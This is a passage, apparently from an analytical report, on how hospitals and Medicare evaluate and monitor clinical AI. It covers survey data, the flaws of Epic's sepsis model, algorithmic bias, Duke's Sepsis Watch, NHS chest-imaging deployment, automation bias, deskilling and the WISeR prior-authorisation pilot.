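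Generative AI is also reaching hospitals with little experience of checking models. Critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but their use of generative AI did not differ significantly. About 12% of hospitals used generative AI but no predictive AI, so they may never have evaluated a model. Among hospitals using generative AI, 85% had tools from companies other than the supplier of their electronic health records, which gives them more suppliers to deal with when something goes wrong.

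Richwine and colleagues do not report how many hospitals evaluated any of this AI, although hospitals supplied that information. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) has separate questions about evaluating predictive and generative tools. The answers have not been published, so the newest national evaluation rates are from 2024 and cover only predictive models. The 2026 questionnaire from the American Hospital Association (2026) adds AI agents, which carry out tasks such as scheduling on their own, to its list of tools. It has no question about whether anyone evaluates the agents.

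### One person's answers

The association sends the survey to each hospital's chief executive and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT complete it. This is usually the chief information officer, who may be describing a programme they run. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), who pooled the 2023 and 2024 surveys in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, warn that managers may misremember, interpret the questions differently or give answers that make their hospital look good.

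The questionnaires also don't define "evaluated", except to require local data. A hospital that tested a model once before launch and another that tests it every month can both report that they evaluated it for accuracy. The question about checks after a model goes live covers "evaluation or monitoring", so a single study would be enough for a yes. Harris Health could have answered yes once it had finished its study of the sepsis alert, even though the alert had been running for well over a year by then. The answers therefore don't show whether a hospital checks a model often enough to notice drift within a month or last checked it years ago.

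Some respondents do not seem to know what AI their hospital has. In 2025, 1,605 hospitals reported using predictive AI, but 1,712 reported at least one predictive use, such as forecasting which patients will deteriorate, so at least 107 hospitals contradicted themselves. Some of them may not have thought of a billing tool or an X-ray reader as a predictive model, but that cannot explain every contradiction, because 1,622 hospitals said they used AI to predict inpatients' risks, 17 more than said they used predictive AI.

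Small changes in the wording of survey questions may matter too. In figures from Everson and colleagues, the share of hospitals with predictive models connected to their record system fell from 68.5% in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Hospitals may have removed some models, but the question had also changed. In 2024 it included apps that staff opened from the record system, while in 2025 hospitals were asked to sort their AI into "integrated" and "not integrated".

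Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. This increase is more likely to reflect a change in the respondents or the survey form than hospitals forgetting who developed their models within a year. Still, a hospital that doesn't know who developed a model can't ask the developer to fix it.

Almost 80% of hospitals using predictive AI reported either all three checks on most of their models or none. Hospitals with a proper testing programme may do every check while those without one do none. Busy respondents may also have ticked the same column all the way down the form.

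Another problem is that about 45% of hospitals in the combined 2023 and 2024 surveys did not respond. These hospitals tended to be smaller, more rural and less likely to belong to a system. Researchers give more weight to the small and rural hospitals that did respond, which corrects for differences they can measure, but they cannot correct for a difference in attitude. If a hospital that neglects its AI is also more likely to ignore a long survey about it, the published rates are too high.

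### Several owners, or none

Hospitals using predictive AI almost always have somebody accountable for evaluating it, at least on paper. In 2024 only 3% chose "none of the above" from a list of five possibilities:

| Accountable for evaluating predictive AI | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| A committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Heads of divisions or departments | 60% |
| A committee for decision support or another non-AI committee | 56% |
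| A senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |

Hospitals could name more than one accountable party, and 74% did. A quarter chose four, and another 13% chose all five. Chang and colleagues compare this shared accountability to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check financial models. That arrangement works because each group has its own job. The hospitals' answers do not show who runs the tests, who reads the results or who can switch a model off. When a department head, two committees and an executive are all accountable, each can reasonably assume that one of the others is checking the AI.

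Naming someone accountable also does not guarantee that anyone checks the models. About 97% of these hospitals named a person or committee accountable, but only 58% reported monitoring all or most of their models after go-live. At least 39% therefore had someone accountable but did not report monitoring most of their models. These hospitals may have set up committees mainly because outsiders expected them to, as Meyer and Rowan's theory would suggest, or the committees may be new and still working through a backlog.

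The survey is therefore a poor test of the prediction that a named owner with time for the job will notice problems sooner. A fair test would need to record how many hours the owner has for the job and whether anyone else must act on the owner's reports.

### Capacity or incentive?

Richer hospitals, members of larger systems and hospitals that develop their own models all report more evaluation, which fits the prediction that spare resources and analysts lead to more monitoring. But these characteristics tend to occur together. Richwine and colleagues found that in 2025 system members were 43 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to use self-developed predictive models, and hospitals with high margins were 15 points more likely than others. Having such a model may not require much expertise, because they think "self-developed" usually means a commercial product that the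 hospital has modified, sometimes only by writing instructions for it.

Large, wealthy hospital systems also have stronger reasons to check. They have reputations to protect and more money to lose in a lawsuit, and a faulty model could affect patients at many hospitals at once. Nong's team suggests that a hospital might skip evaluation because of cost or a lack of technical skill. It might also have no financial reason to evaluate, underestimate the harm a model could do, or think that nobody requires it to check. More analysts would not necessarily change those last three reasons. The survey has no question about reasons, so it cannot show which matter most.

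Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals testing most of their models for bias rose from 46% to 62% among hospitals in systems, but only from 30% to 31% among independent hospitals. Hiring more analysts is unlikely to explain such a fast rise, so managers at hospitals in systems had probably become more concerned about bias, or at least about being able to report that they had tested for it. Independent hospitals may have felt the same pressure but lacked the staff to respond, or they may have felt less pressure, if regulators and journalists pay more attention to big systems.

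Nong has suggested reviving the approach the federal government took during the rollout of electronic records, when it set up regional centres to give hospitals and clinics technical help. If such centres opened in some regions before others, researchers could compare independent hospitals that had help with testing AI to similar hospitals still waiting for it. Both groups would face the same national rules and payments. If monitoring increased only where centres had opened, that would be good evidence that hospitals had lacked the means to do it. If hospitals ignored the free help, weak incentives would be the better explanation.

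## What happened in early clinical AI deployments?

National surveys show how many hospitals report checking their AI, but not what they found or what they did about it. Published accounts of a few early deployments give more detail. In the best documented one, researchers at a university hospital measured a serious fault in a model the hospital had bought, and the hospital was still using it three years later.

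### Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on. A Michigan study published in June 2021 found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, and the model reached the alert level of 6 in 6,971 of them (18%). Those 6,971 stays included only 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis, which gave the model a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The University of Michigan explained that staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

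Doctors were already treating most of the 843 patients. Only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly, so the model flagged about 38 patients for each one whose treatment it might have sped up.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It called the researchers' set-up hypothetical and said their threshold was low, suited to a team that wants to assess many patients. Epic argued that each health system has to balance missed cases against false alarms for its own staff. It also said the hospital might otherwise have missed the 183 patients.

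Epic was right that thresholds involve a trade-off, but 6 was an ordinary choice. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michigan's operations committee had picked 6 for the hospital's own alerts and that Epic recommended a level between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model was already missing two-thirds of cases and would have missed more.

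Kamran's team also found a worse problem. The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already started treating the patient for a suspected infection. The researchers took 77,582 stays at Michigan and changed only which scores they counted:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
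| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUROC is no better than guessing, so the model was no use for finding patients before their doctors did. The bottom row also describes the usual situation, because in 85% of sepsis cases doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The bottom row is a strict test, since doctors order some of these things, such as fluids, for patients they do not suspect of having sepsis. But a hospital that compared every score with the final diagnosis would have been reassured by the result in the top row.

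*Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes another study with a similar result. Two older scoring systems detected more of the sepsis cases than Epic's model did, and detected them sooner.

### The alerts that Michigan switched off

Michigan's nurses reported a different problem more than a year before the accuracy study came out. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first Covid patient, they said there were too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later examined the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, comparing a week shortly before each system's first Covid case with a week shortly after it. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day.

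Michigan's committee for governing clinical AI decided to stop the alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter co-signed by the committee's chair, explains that Covid had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Nurses could report the problem, the committee had the authority to respond, and stopping the alerts did not require Epic's help.

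It is harder to say whether the committee was right, because Wong and colleagues did not measure how accurate the alerts were during the surge. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. As at the Brigham, users had complained about alerts they could see, but the two-thirds of sepsis cases that the model missed in ordinary times had not led to a pause.

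Michigan later turned the alerts back on. Wong and colleagues report that all four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study used the original model for live alerts until they changed to the new version. Michigan's data on the new version begin in November 2024. The hospital had analysts, a governance committee and a widely read study by its own researchers, so it must have known about the fault when it kept the old model. Managers may have thought a weak alert was better than none. Federal agencies judge hospitals on sepsis, which also gives managers a reason to want some kind of alert.

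### The replacement

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study came out, and released it the following year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The published criticism therefore can't have started the redesign, though Epic may have heard similar complaints from customers. In making the changes, Epic conceded much of what the critics had argued. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that Epic was adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it with patients.

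Hospitals had good reason to follow that advice. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a comparison of nine hospitals, the original model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

The new model is clearly better. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at the four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The new model was nearly as accurate when they counted only scores from before doctors acted. But at Michigan, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% of flagged patients had sepsis. The 60% excludes patients who became septic before the model could score them reliably. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

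Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, tested the new model before deciding whether to use it, as described in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained the model on about 250,000 of the system's own past visits, then ran it for more than five months in 2024 without showing anyone the scores. They compared the scores with three standard definitions of sepsis, because hospitals use different ones for research, quality reporting and public health. The same 198,494 visits contained 5,832 cases under one definition and 2,366 under another, and the model's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across the three. A hospital that tests its own model still has to choose a definition, the kind of choice Michigan and Epic had argued over.

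Two of Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals are critical access hospitals. Together they had only 102 sepsis cases during the test, even under the broadest definition, so neither could have learned much alone. Because they belonged to a large system, they got a locally trained model and a reasonably precise estimate of how well it ranked their patients (an AUROC of 0.89).

A test at three Boston-area hospitals run by Tufts Medicine suggests that even careful evaluations can overstate the model's performance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* used the new version without local training. When the researchers judged it by each patient's highest score, as most studies do, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every correct one. But staff see alerts as they happen and can't know which score will be the highest. When the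 researchers judged the predictions hour by hour, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one.

Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one to spare their staff. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and in their simulation an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts. When the Tufts researchers tried this, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. A hospital that mutes alerts needs to test the muted version, since that is what its staff will see.

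### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

Health systems also use commercial algorithms to decide which patients with complex needs should get extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined one that affected millions of people. At any given risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. The algorithm based its scores on predicted healthcare costs, and Black patients had lower costs than equally sick White patients because they had less access to care. Obermeyer's team calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

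The algorithm had this fault from the start, so this was not drift. A health system that compared predicted costs with actual costs would have concluded that the algorithm worked well. Even a check for bias could have missed the fault if it tested only whether the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. To find the fault, somebody had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict, and then compare the scores with records of illness, which the health systems already held.

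Staff were also unlikely to notice. Nurses who provided the extra help met the patients the algorithm had selected and had no particular reason to look for those it hadn't. Managers may also have thought cost was a sensible target if they hoped the programme would save money.

Each health system could have stopped using the score, but only the developer could correct it for everyone. Obermeyer's team took the finding to the developer, which reproduced it in its own national data and worked with the team on a version that accounted for health as well as cost. The outside researchers had asked a question that neither the developer nor its customers seem to have asked.

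### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built its own sepsis tool, Sepsis Watch, and planned from the start for someone to look after it. Clinicians proposed the project in October 2015, and the tool went live in the emergency department in November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes a team of statisticians, data scientists, engineers and clinicians. According to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, the model was trained on data from 42,000 hospital stays to predict sepsis up to four hours ahead.

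Duke also had a strong incentive. It was doing badly on a federal measure of how promptly hospitals complete the recommended treatment for sepsis, and the government was moving towards publishing the results. Duke's leaders then assembled the staff to address this, so the incentive seems to have come before much of the capacity. A hospital with less money might have responded to the same pressure by switching on whatever alert came with its record software.

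An earlier alert system at Duke had worn out the staff without improving patients' outcomes. The team therefore sent the new warnings to a few rapid response nurses, who already went to patients in trouble across the hospital. These nurses reviewed the list on a tablet or phone and rang an emergency doctor about every patient who had sepsis or was at high risk. The doctor had to confirm the diagnosis before the patient moved to the treatment list. An early version of the app could hide a patient for 12 hours, much like the muting that did badly in the Tufts test. The team removed that feature so that every patient stayed visible.

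Duke tested the model silently before launch and built tools to monitor it afterwards. During the six-month pilot, the system was available 99.34% of the time, with about 29 hours of downtime. The team recorded four interruptions, including one in which the data stopped updating. Users might easily have missed that one, because old data can look normal on a screen.

The plan did not cover all the work that fell to the nurses. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, report that Sepsis Watch disrupted the hospital's social structures, which people had to repair before the technology could work as intended. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* says the tool disrupted power dynamics and the flow of information, among other things. The nurses used what they knew of other teams' schedules to ease the disruption. PS News (2023) adds that the work included designing new ways to communicate,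 writing training materials and dealing with workplace politics.

Some of this work arose because Duke's clinical leaders had been willing to accept a model that was harder to explain if it performed better. When doctors asked why the tool had flagged a patient, a nurse had to answer. "I wouldn’t have a good answer because it’s based on an algorithm," Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, said in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. The article gives Sarro and the other nurses much of the credit for the tool's survival. If that is right, a hospital that adopted Duke's software without giving nurses a similar role might well have ended up with another ignored alert.

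Elish also co-authored papers with Duke's own team, including *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). That probably gave her better access, and her account is unflattering about how smoothly the technology fitted in, but it is not an independent audit.

These accounts also do not establish that patients did better. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a review, credits Sepsis Watch with improving treatment, but the figures it quotes, such as 62% of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours, predate the launch. The review also gives daily averages of 14 patients who met the criteria for sepsis and 7 at high risk, so nurses had roughly 21 patients a day to ring doctors about, on top of their other duties.

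### Chest scans in England

In 2023 NHS England set up a £21 million fund for AI that helps staff read chest X-rays and CT scans, partly to find lung cancer sooner. The money went to 12 regional imaging networks covering 66 hospital trusts, which were due to start using the tools in December 2023. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, found that the first sites began using them in May 2024. The tools were running at 24 trusts by November 2024. By June 2025, a year and a half after the planned start, 43 trusts were using them and 23 still were not.

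Much of the delay came from contracts and paperwork. Suppliers that lost a bid questioned the decision, and some brought legal challenges. The networks chose the tools but had no authority to sign for the trusts, so some networks appointed a lead trust to handle the contract and others left each trust to sign its own. Trusts also had their own safety forms, and many would not or could not accept anyone else's. Trusts had suffered under the National Programme for IT because they had no contract with the companies. They had more control this time, but the process was slow because 66 trusts each had to exercise it.

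Some of the delay was useful. Project teams tested the tools on old scans and ran them in the background before staff relied on them. During its safety assessment, one site considered how to ensure that only trained staff used the AI, since it did not control individual access to its imaging system. The site decided to keep a training log, but recognised that this would be much harder in an emergency department with a large, changing staff. With a faster rollout, the site might not have considered the problem until the AI was already in use.

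Some members of the panels that chose the tools told the researchers they weren't confident they could tell the bids apart, and others had more technical documents than they could digest. Sixteen suppliers bid in the ten networks studied, but only two won contracts. A fault in either product could therefore affect many trusts at once, though trusts with the same product can compare their results.

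NHS England built monitoring into the programme. Networks had to supply data on the AI's impact every six months, and they received their funding only after supplying figures from before the launch. Seven of the ten networks still had trouble producing the data quickly. The figures were often in separate systems that many trusts could not link automatically, so staff spent extra time extracting them. Networks with a central data system or a data analyst found it easier.

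This is some of the clearest evidence so far that incentives alone are not enough. The networks had a direct financial reason to measure benefit, and most still found it hard. But they did not refuse or fail, which suggests that payment does produce some monitoring, though it is slow and takes staff time. Measures of benefit, such as shorter waits, also may not show whether a tool is missing cancers.

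The problems may be worse than the evaluation suggests. Two of the 12 networks did not take part, one of them because it was having so much trouble with implementation. The delays also prevented the researchers from studying what happened once staff used the tools every day. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* sets out a follow-up study of this everyday use.

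### Who found the faults

The researchers who found the faults at Michigan and in the care-management algorithm could link each patient's score to that patient's outcome. They also had months for the analysis, and their jobs did not depend on the tool's success. An academic can build a career on showing that a popular product fails, while a hospital quality manager who does so faces an awkward meeting and possibly a dispute with a supplier. Because the monitoring team at Duke had built the tool it was checking, it had the data and the time but also a stake in the tool's success.

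Careful measurement was also slow. The Michigan accuracy study came out 20 months after its data ended in October 2019, while the nurses' complaints stopped the alerts within weeks. But complaints would not have revealed that the sepsis model followed doctors' decisions, or that the care-management algorithm passed over sick patients.

The response depended on who received the information. At Michigan, the nurses' reports reached a committee that could switch the alerts off. The accuracy study reached the whole profession, but its publication did not require anyone at the hospital to make a decision. This supports the prediction about a named owner slightly more than the national survey did. It also suggests that an owner should have to respond to evidence from outside the monitoring programme, including from researchers in the same building.

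None of these tools was generative. Hospitals can eventually compare a sepsis score or a marked X-ray with a diagnosis, but they have no such obvious check for a drafted note or a summary. Even hospitals that learned to test predictive models would need different methods to find faults in generative tools, and clinicians would probably have to read a lot of the output.

Nearly all the published tests come from research hospitals. Harris Health is a county system, but the study by Ostermayer and colleagues had authors from two medical schools. MetroHealth in Cleveland, the safety-net hospital in the 2026 study, had researchers from Case Western Reserve University. Hospitals without such connections may have found the same faults but not published them. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that Epic's original model sent so many alerts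 that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

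## Can the staff who use a tool provide the oversight?

Many organisations rely on whoever reads an AI system's output to catch its mistakes, and the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign people to oversee them. A doctor who reads an AI-drafted letter before signing it can correct a wrong dose, but will find it much harder to notice that the software has begun to get more doses wrong.

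Suppose 30 doctors each check ten outputs a month, and the share containing an error doubles from 5% to 10%. Each doctor would go from seeing one error every two months to seeing one a month, which hardly anyone would notice. To detect the change reliably, someone has to add up the errors that all the doctors find. The total would rise from about 15 a month to 30, and chance alone would produce a jump that large less than one time in a thousand.

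Individual reviewers also seldom learn whether they were right. An emergency doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert may send the patient to a ward and never hear what happened next. Even a doctor who kept careful notes would have no comparison group, so could not tell whether three errors this month were due to a worsening tool, harder cases or bad luck.

### When the model is wrong

To catch an error, a reviewer has to disagree with the software. Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in an experiment published in 2023. They gave clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it. McKnight's Senior Living reports that the 457 clinicians judged two cases without AI and then six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the model was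 systematically biased. About half the clinicians also saw an explanation of each prediction.

| What clinicians saw | Change from their 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | About −9 points |

Clinicians shown the biased model's advice were less accurate than they had been with no AI, when their accuracy was about 73%. They would have stayed at that level if they had ignored the model. This is an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to go along with a machine's advice. The model's explanations should have revealed the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But the explanations made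 only a small difference, which could easily have been due to chance.

The clinicians could not examine the patients they read about, and half the predictions they saw came from a faulty model, so the drop in a real hospital could be smaller or larger. It is still worrying for anyone who relies on clinicians to catch a model's mistakes. A model that relies on bone density would probably make many of its mistakes on old patients. A table of errors by age might reveal this after a few hundred cases, but a clinician looking at one 85-year-old has only a plausible diagnosis to go on.

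### Losing practice

Reviewers may also get worse at a task once AI helps them with it, a problem known as *deskilling*. The best-known evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland that introduced AI to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues compared only procedures that doctors did without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

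The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. The review's search found no other direct evidence of deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* also reports that randomised trials suggested the AI would raise detection rates, but more recent studies in ordinary practice have cast doubt on whether it does.

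If the effect is real, the doctors themselves could hardly have noticed it. Each did an average of about 42 of these procedures before the change and 34 after. With so few, chance alone would move a doctor's detection rate by 10 points or more about one time in three. The fall of 6 points was visible only in pooled records. Norway's national register, Gastronet, uses the share of colonoscopies in which doctors find a polyp of at least 5 mm as a measure of quality. A register like that can follow both the doctors and the AI over time.

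Deskilling would also make it harder to stop using a bad tool. A hospital that switches one off assumes its staff can go back to working as they did before. If the staff have lost some of their skill, patients may be worse off for a while, which gives managers a reason to keep a tool they know is flawed.

### Do rules on human oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, he said, so the policies create a false sense of security. A government agency can adopt a questionable algorithm, defend it by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would require the institution to justify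 using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed.

The usual reply is that human review fails when organisations put too few resources into it, and that trained reviewers with enough time and the authority to disagree do improve decisions. Some evidence supports this. Duke had a few rapid response nurses check its sepsis tool, and doctors had to answer their calls. The clinicians in Jabbour's study did slightly better with the standard model than without it. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested ways of dividing chest X-rays between doctors and an AI model that looked for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. The model tended to be more accurate than doctors on X-rays they were unsure about, while doctors were more accurate where the model's confidence was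 low. The best results came from having the model read every X-ray first and pass the low-confidence ones to doctors, which worked better than using either alone.

But under that arrangement the doctors concentrate on the cases where they add most, and nobody checks the ones where the model is confident. It works only if the model's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong, and somebody has to keep checking that this is so.

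Green and his critics could probably agree that an organisation that relies on human review should be able to show how often its reviewers catch independently confirmed errors. Jabbour's experiment shows that researchers can measure this before a tool goes live.

### Medicare's AI reviewers

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled, began a large trial of AI with human review in January 2026. Under the pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), doctors in six states must seek approval in advance for 13 services, such as spinal injections for back pain, or have their claims reviewed before payment. Private companies use AI to assess the requests.

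In Texas, where Cohere Health reviews requests, 62% were approved at first, rising to 84% after human review. Clinicians therefore saw 38 of every 100 requests and approved 22 (58%) of those. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) interprets this as reviewers reversing more than half of what the machine had not approved.

That essay discusses the figures alongside records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained by suing the government. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) published more than 800 pages of these records in October, in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. But the Texas figures were public by March, when EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) attributed them to officials quoted in the Washington Post. EFF's list of what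 the released records contain does not include these figures.

The 58% is less damning given how the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, describes the process. Its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the aim is for software to approve as many requests as possible automatically, while a clinician must review every refusal. The software may therefore have passed the 38 requests to a person without judging that any of them broke the rules. Some requests may also have been incomplete at first, since PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* describes the 62% as approvals "on the first submission". If a doctor's office left out a scan and sent it later, the reviewer who then approved the request was not correcting the AI. Cohere's chief medical officer expects approval rates to improve as doctors learn what documents to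 send.

So the same 22 approvals could reflect mistakes by the AI, caution by the AI or missing paperwork. Mistakes would be a reason to repair the software, caution might be a reason to leave it alone, and missing paperwork would be a reason to improve the form.

Human review also seems to have let some mistakes through. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) reports that James Webb, an Oklahoma radiologist, had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the reviewer refused the request because of numbness. An Arizona doctor who asked for an injection in a patient's neck received a refusal about the middle of the back. Doctors suspect that AI made up these details. The head of Humata Health, the contractor in Oklahoma, said he had not heard of any such errors. A clinician had to review every refusal, so if these two anecdotes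 from frustrated doctors are accurate, a clinician either made the mistakes or failed to catch them.

The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) reports EFF's concern that the clinicians may lack the time and authority to override the software. The contractors also earn a share of the savings when Medicare does not pay. But CMS audits decisions, cuts payments for inaccurate or late ones, and pays nothing for a refusal that a patient or doctor overturns on appeal, according to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. According to EFF, though, a low quality score costs a contractor only 5% to 10% of its payment.

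CMS was in a better position than any reviewer to see that something was wrong. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes the letters CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March 2026. CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some of them for 23 days. It also questioned the pattern of refusals at Virtix Health in Washington state, which, according to EFF's records, refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. A Virtix reviewer who refused most of the day's requests could not have known whether that was unusual, but CMS could compare six companies. Doctors' complaints also helped, and the letter to Virtix mentions several. Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed.

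### Counting overrides

An *override* is a user's decision to reject or change what the software produced. Counting overrides across many cases can show how the tool is performing. CMS planned to collect much of the data needed for this from its contractors, including approvals, refusals, resubmissions and appeal results. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals also record how long each review took. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on a refusal is unlikely to have read the patient's file.

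Sites can compare their counts if they all count the same thing. In Texas, 74% of approvals (62 of every 84) came at the first step. Humata's chief executive told KFF Health News that the company's software immediately approved 88% of cases where the clinical data supported approval. Humata may have better software or easier cases, or it may define its figure differently.

A steady override rate can still be misleading, because it depends on the staff as well as the tool. It is the share of outputs that are wrong and that staff catch, plus the share that are right and that staff reject anyway. Suppose a tool's error rate doubles while its users, who have come to trust it, catch only half as large a share of the errors as before:

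| | At launch | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with an error | 5% | 10% |
| Share of errors that staff catch | 80% | 40% |
| Share of correct outputs that staff reject | 2% | 2% |
| **Override rate** | **5.9%** | **5.8%** |
| Outputs with an error that nobody catches | 1% | 6% |

The override rate hardly changes, yet staff miss six times as many errors. The Michigan and Polish results suggest that this is a realistic danger. To detect it, someone has to check a random sample of the outputs that staff accepted, ideally without knowing what the AI or the first reviewer decided.

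WISeR has a gap of this kind, because the rule on clinician review covers only refusals. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. A contractor that did this would issue no refusals for a clinician to overturn, so its record of overrides would look perfect. Only an audit of approvals could show how much of the approved care met Medicare's rules.

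Overrides are most useful when staff record a reason, even one chosen from a list. The options "missing document", "wrong patient details" and "disagree with the recommendation" would have been enough to resolve most of the confusion over Texas. The list has to be short, because people in a hurry will pick whatever is at the top.

### Who asks the staff after go-live?

Clinicians seem to have more say in designing AI tools than in overseeing them. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies in which clinical staff helped to develop, test or introduce such tools. Staff mainly helped to define what a tool should do, fit it into their work and design its screens. In several projects they also influenced which data the developers used. Doctors took part in nearly all the studies and nurses in many, but other staff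 only occasionally.

The review covered implementation and evaluation as well as design, so it could have included staff involvement after go-live. But its examples of staff helping with evaluation are usability tests, simulations and sessions in which people think aloud as they use the software, all of which a developer can do before launch. Common problems included lack of time and limited continuity, and the studies rarely discussed fairness or bias. Rambach and colleagues caution that publications often leave out parts of a project, so some teams may have kept consulting staff without reporting it.

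They also warn that developers sometimes consult users to justify decisions they have already made, which is close to Green's complaint about oversight rules.

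## What does working oversight consist of, and who can afford it?

Since individual users can rarely tell that a tool is getting worse, someone has to collect the results and act on them. Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, has published one of the more detailed accounts of how to do this. It employs data scientists and treats a great many patients, so most hospitals could not simply copy its approach.

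### Stanford's three checks

Keyes and colleagues divide Stanford's monitoring into system integrity, performance and impact. Roughly, staff check whether a tool is running, whether its answers are right and whether it does any good. The written plan for each tool covers the measures and when to review them, as well as who must respond. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the framework, adds who is responsible for each check:

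| Check | Typical measures | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Time in service, delays, errors, broken data feeds | Data and software engineers |
| Performance | Positive predictive value, drift, agreement with clinicians' labels | Data scientists and clinical informaticians |
| Impact | Use by staff, follow-up of flagged patients, benefit | Analysts and the managers whose service uses the tool |

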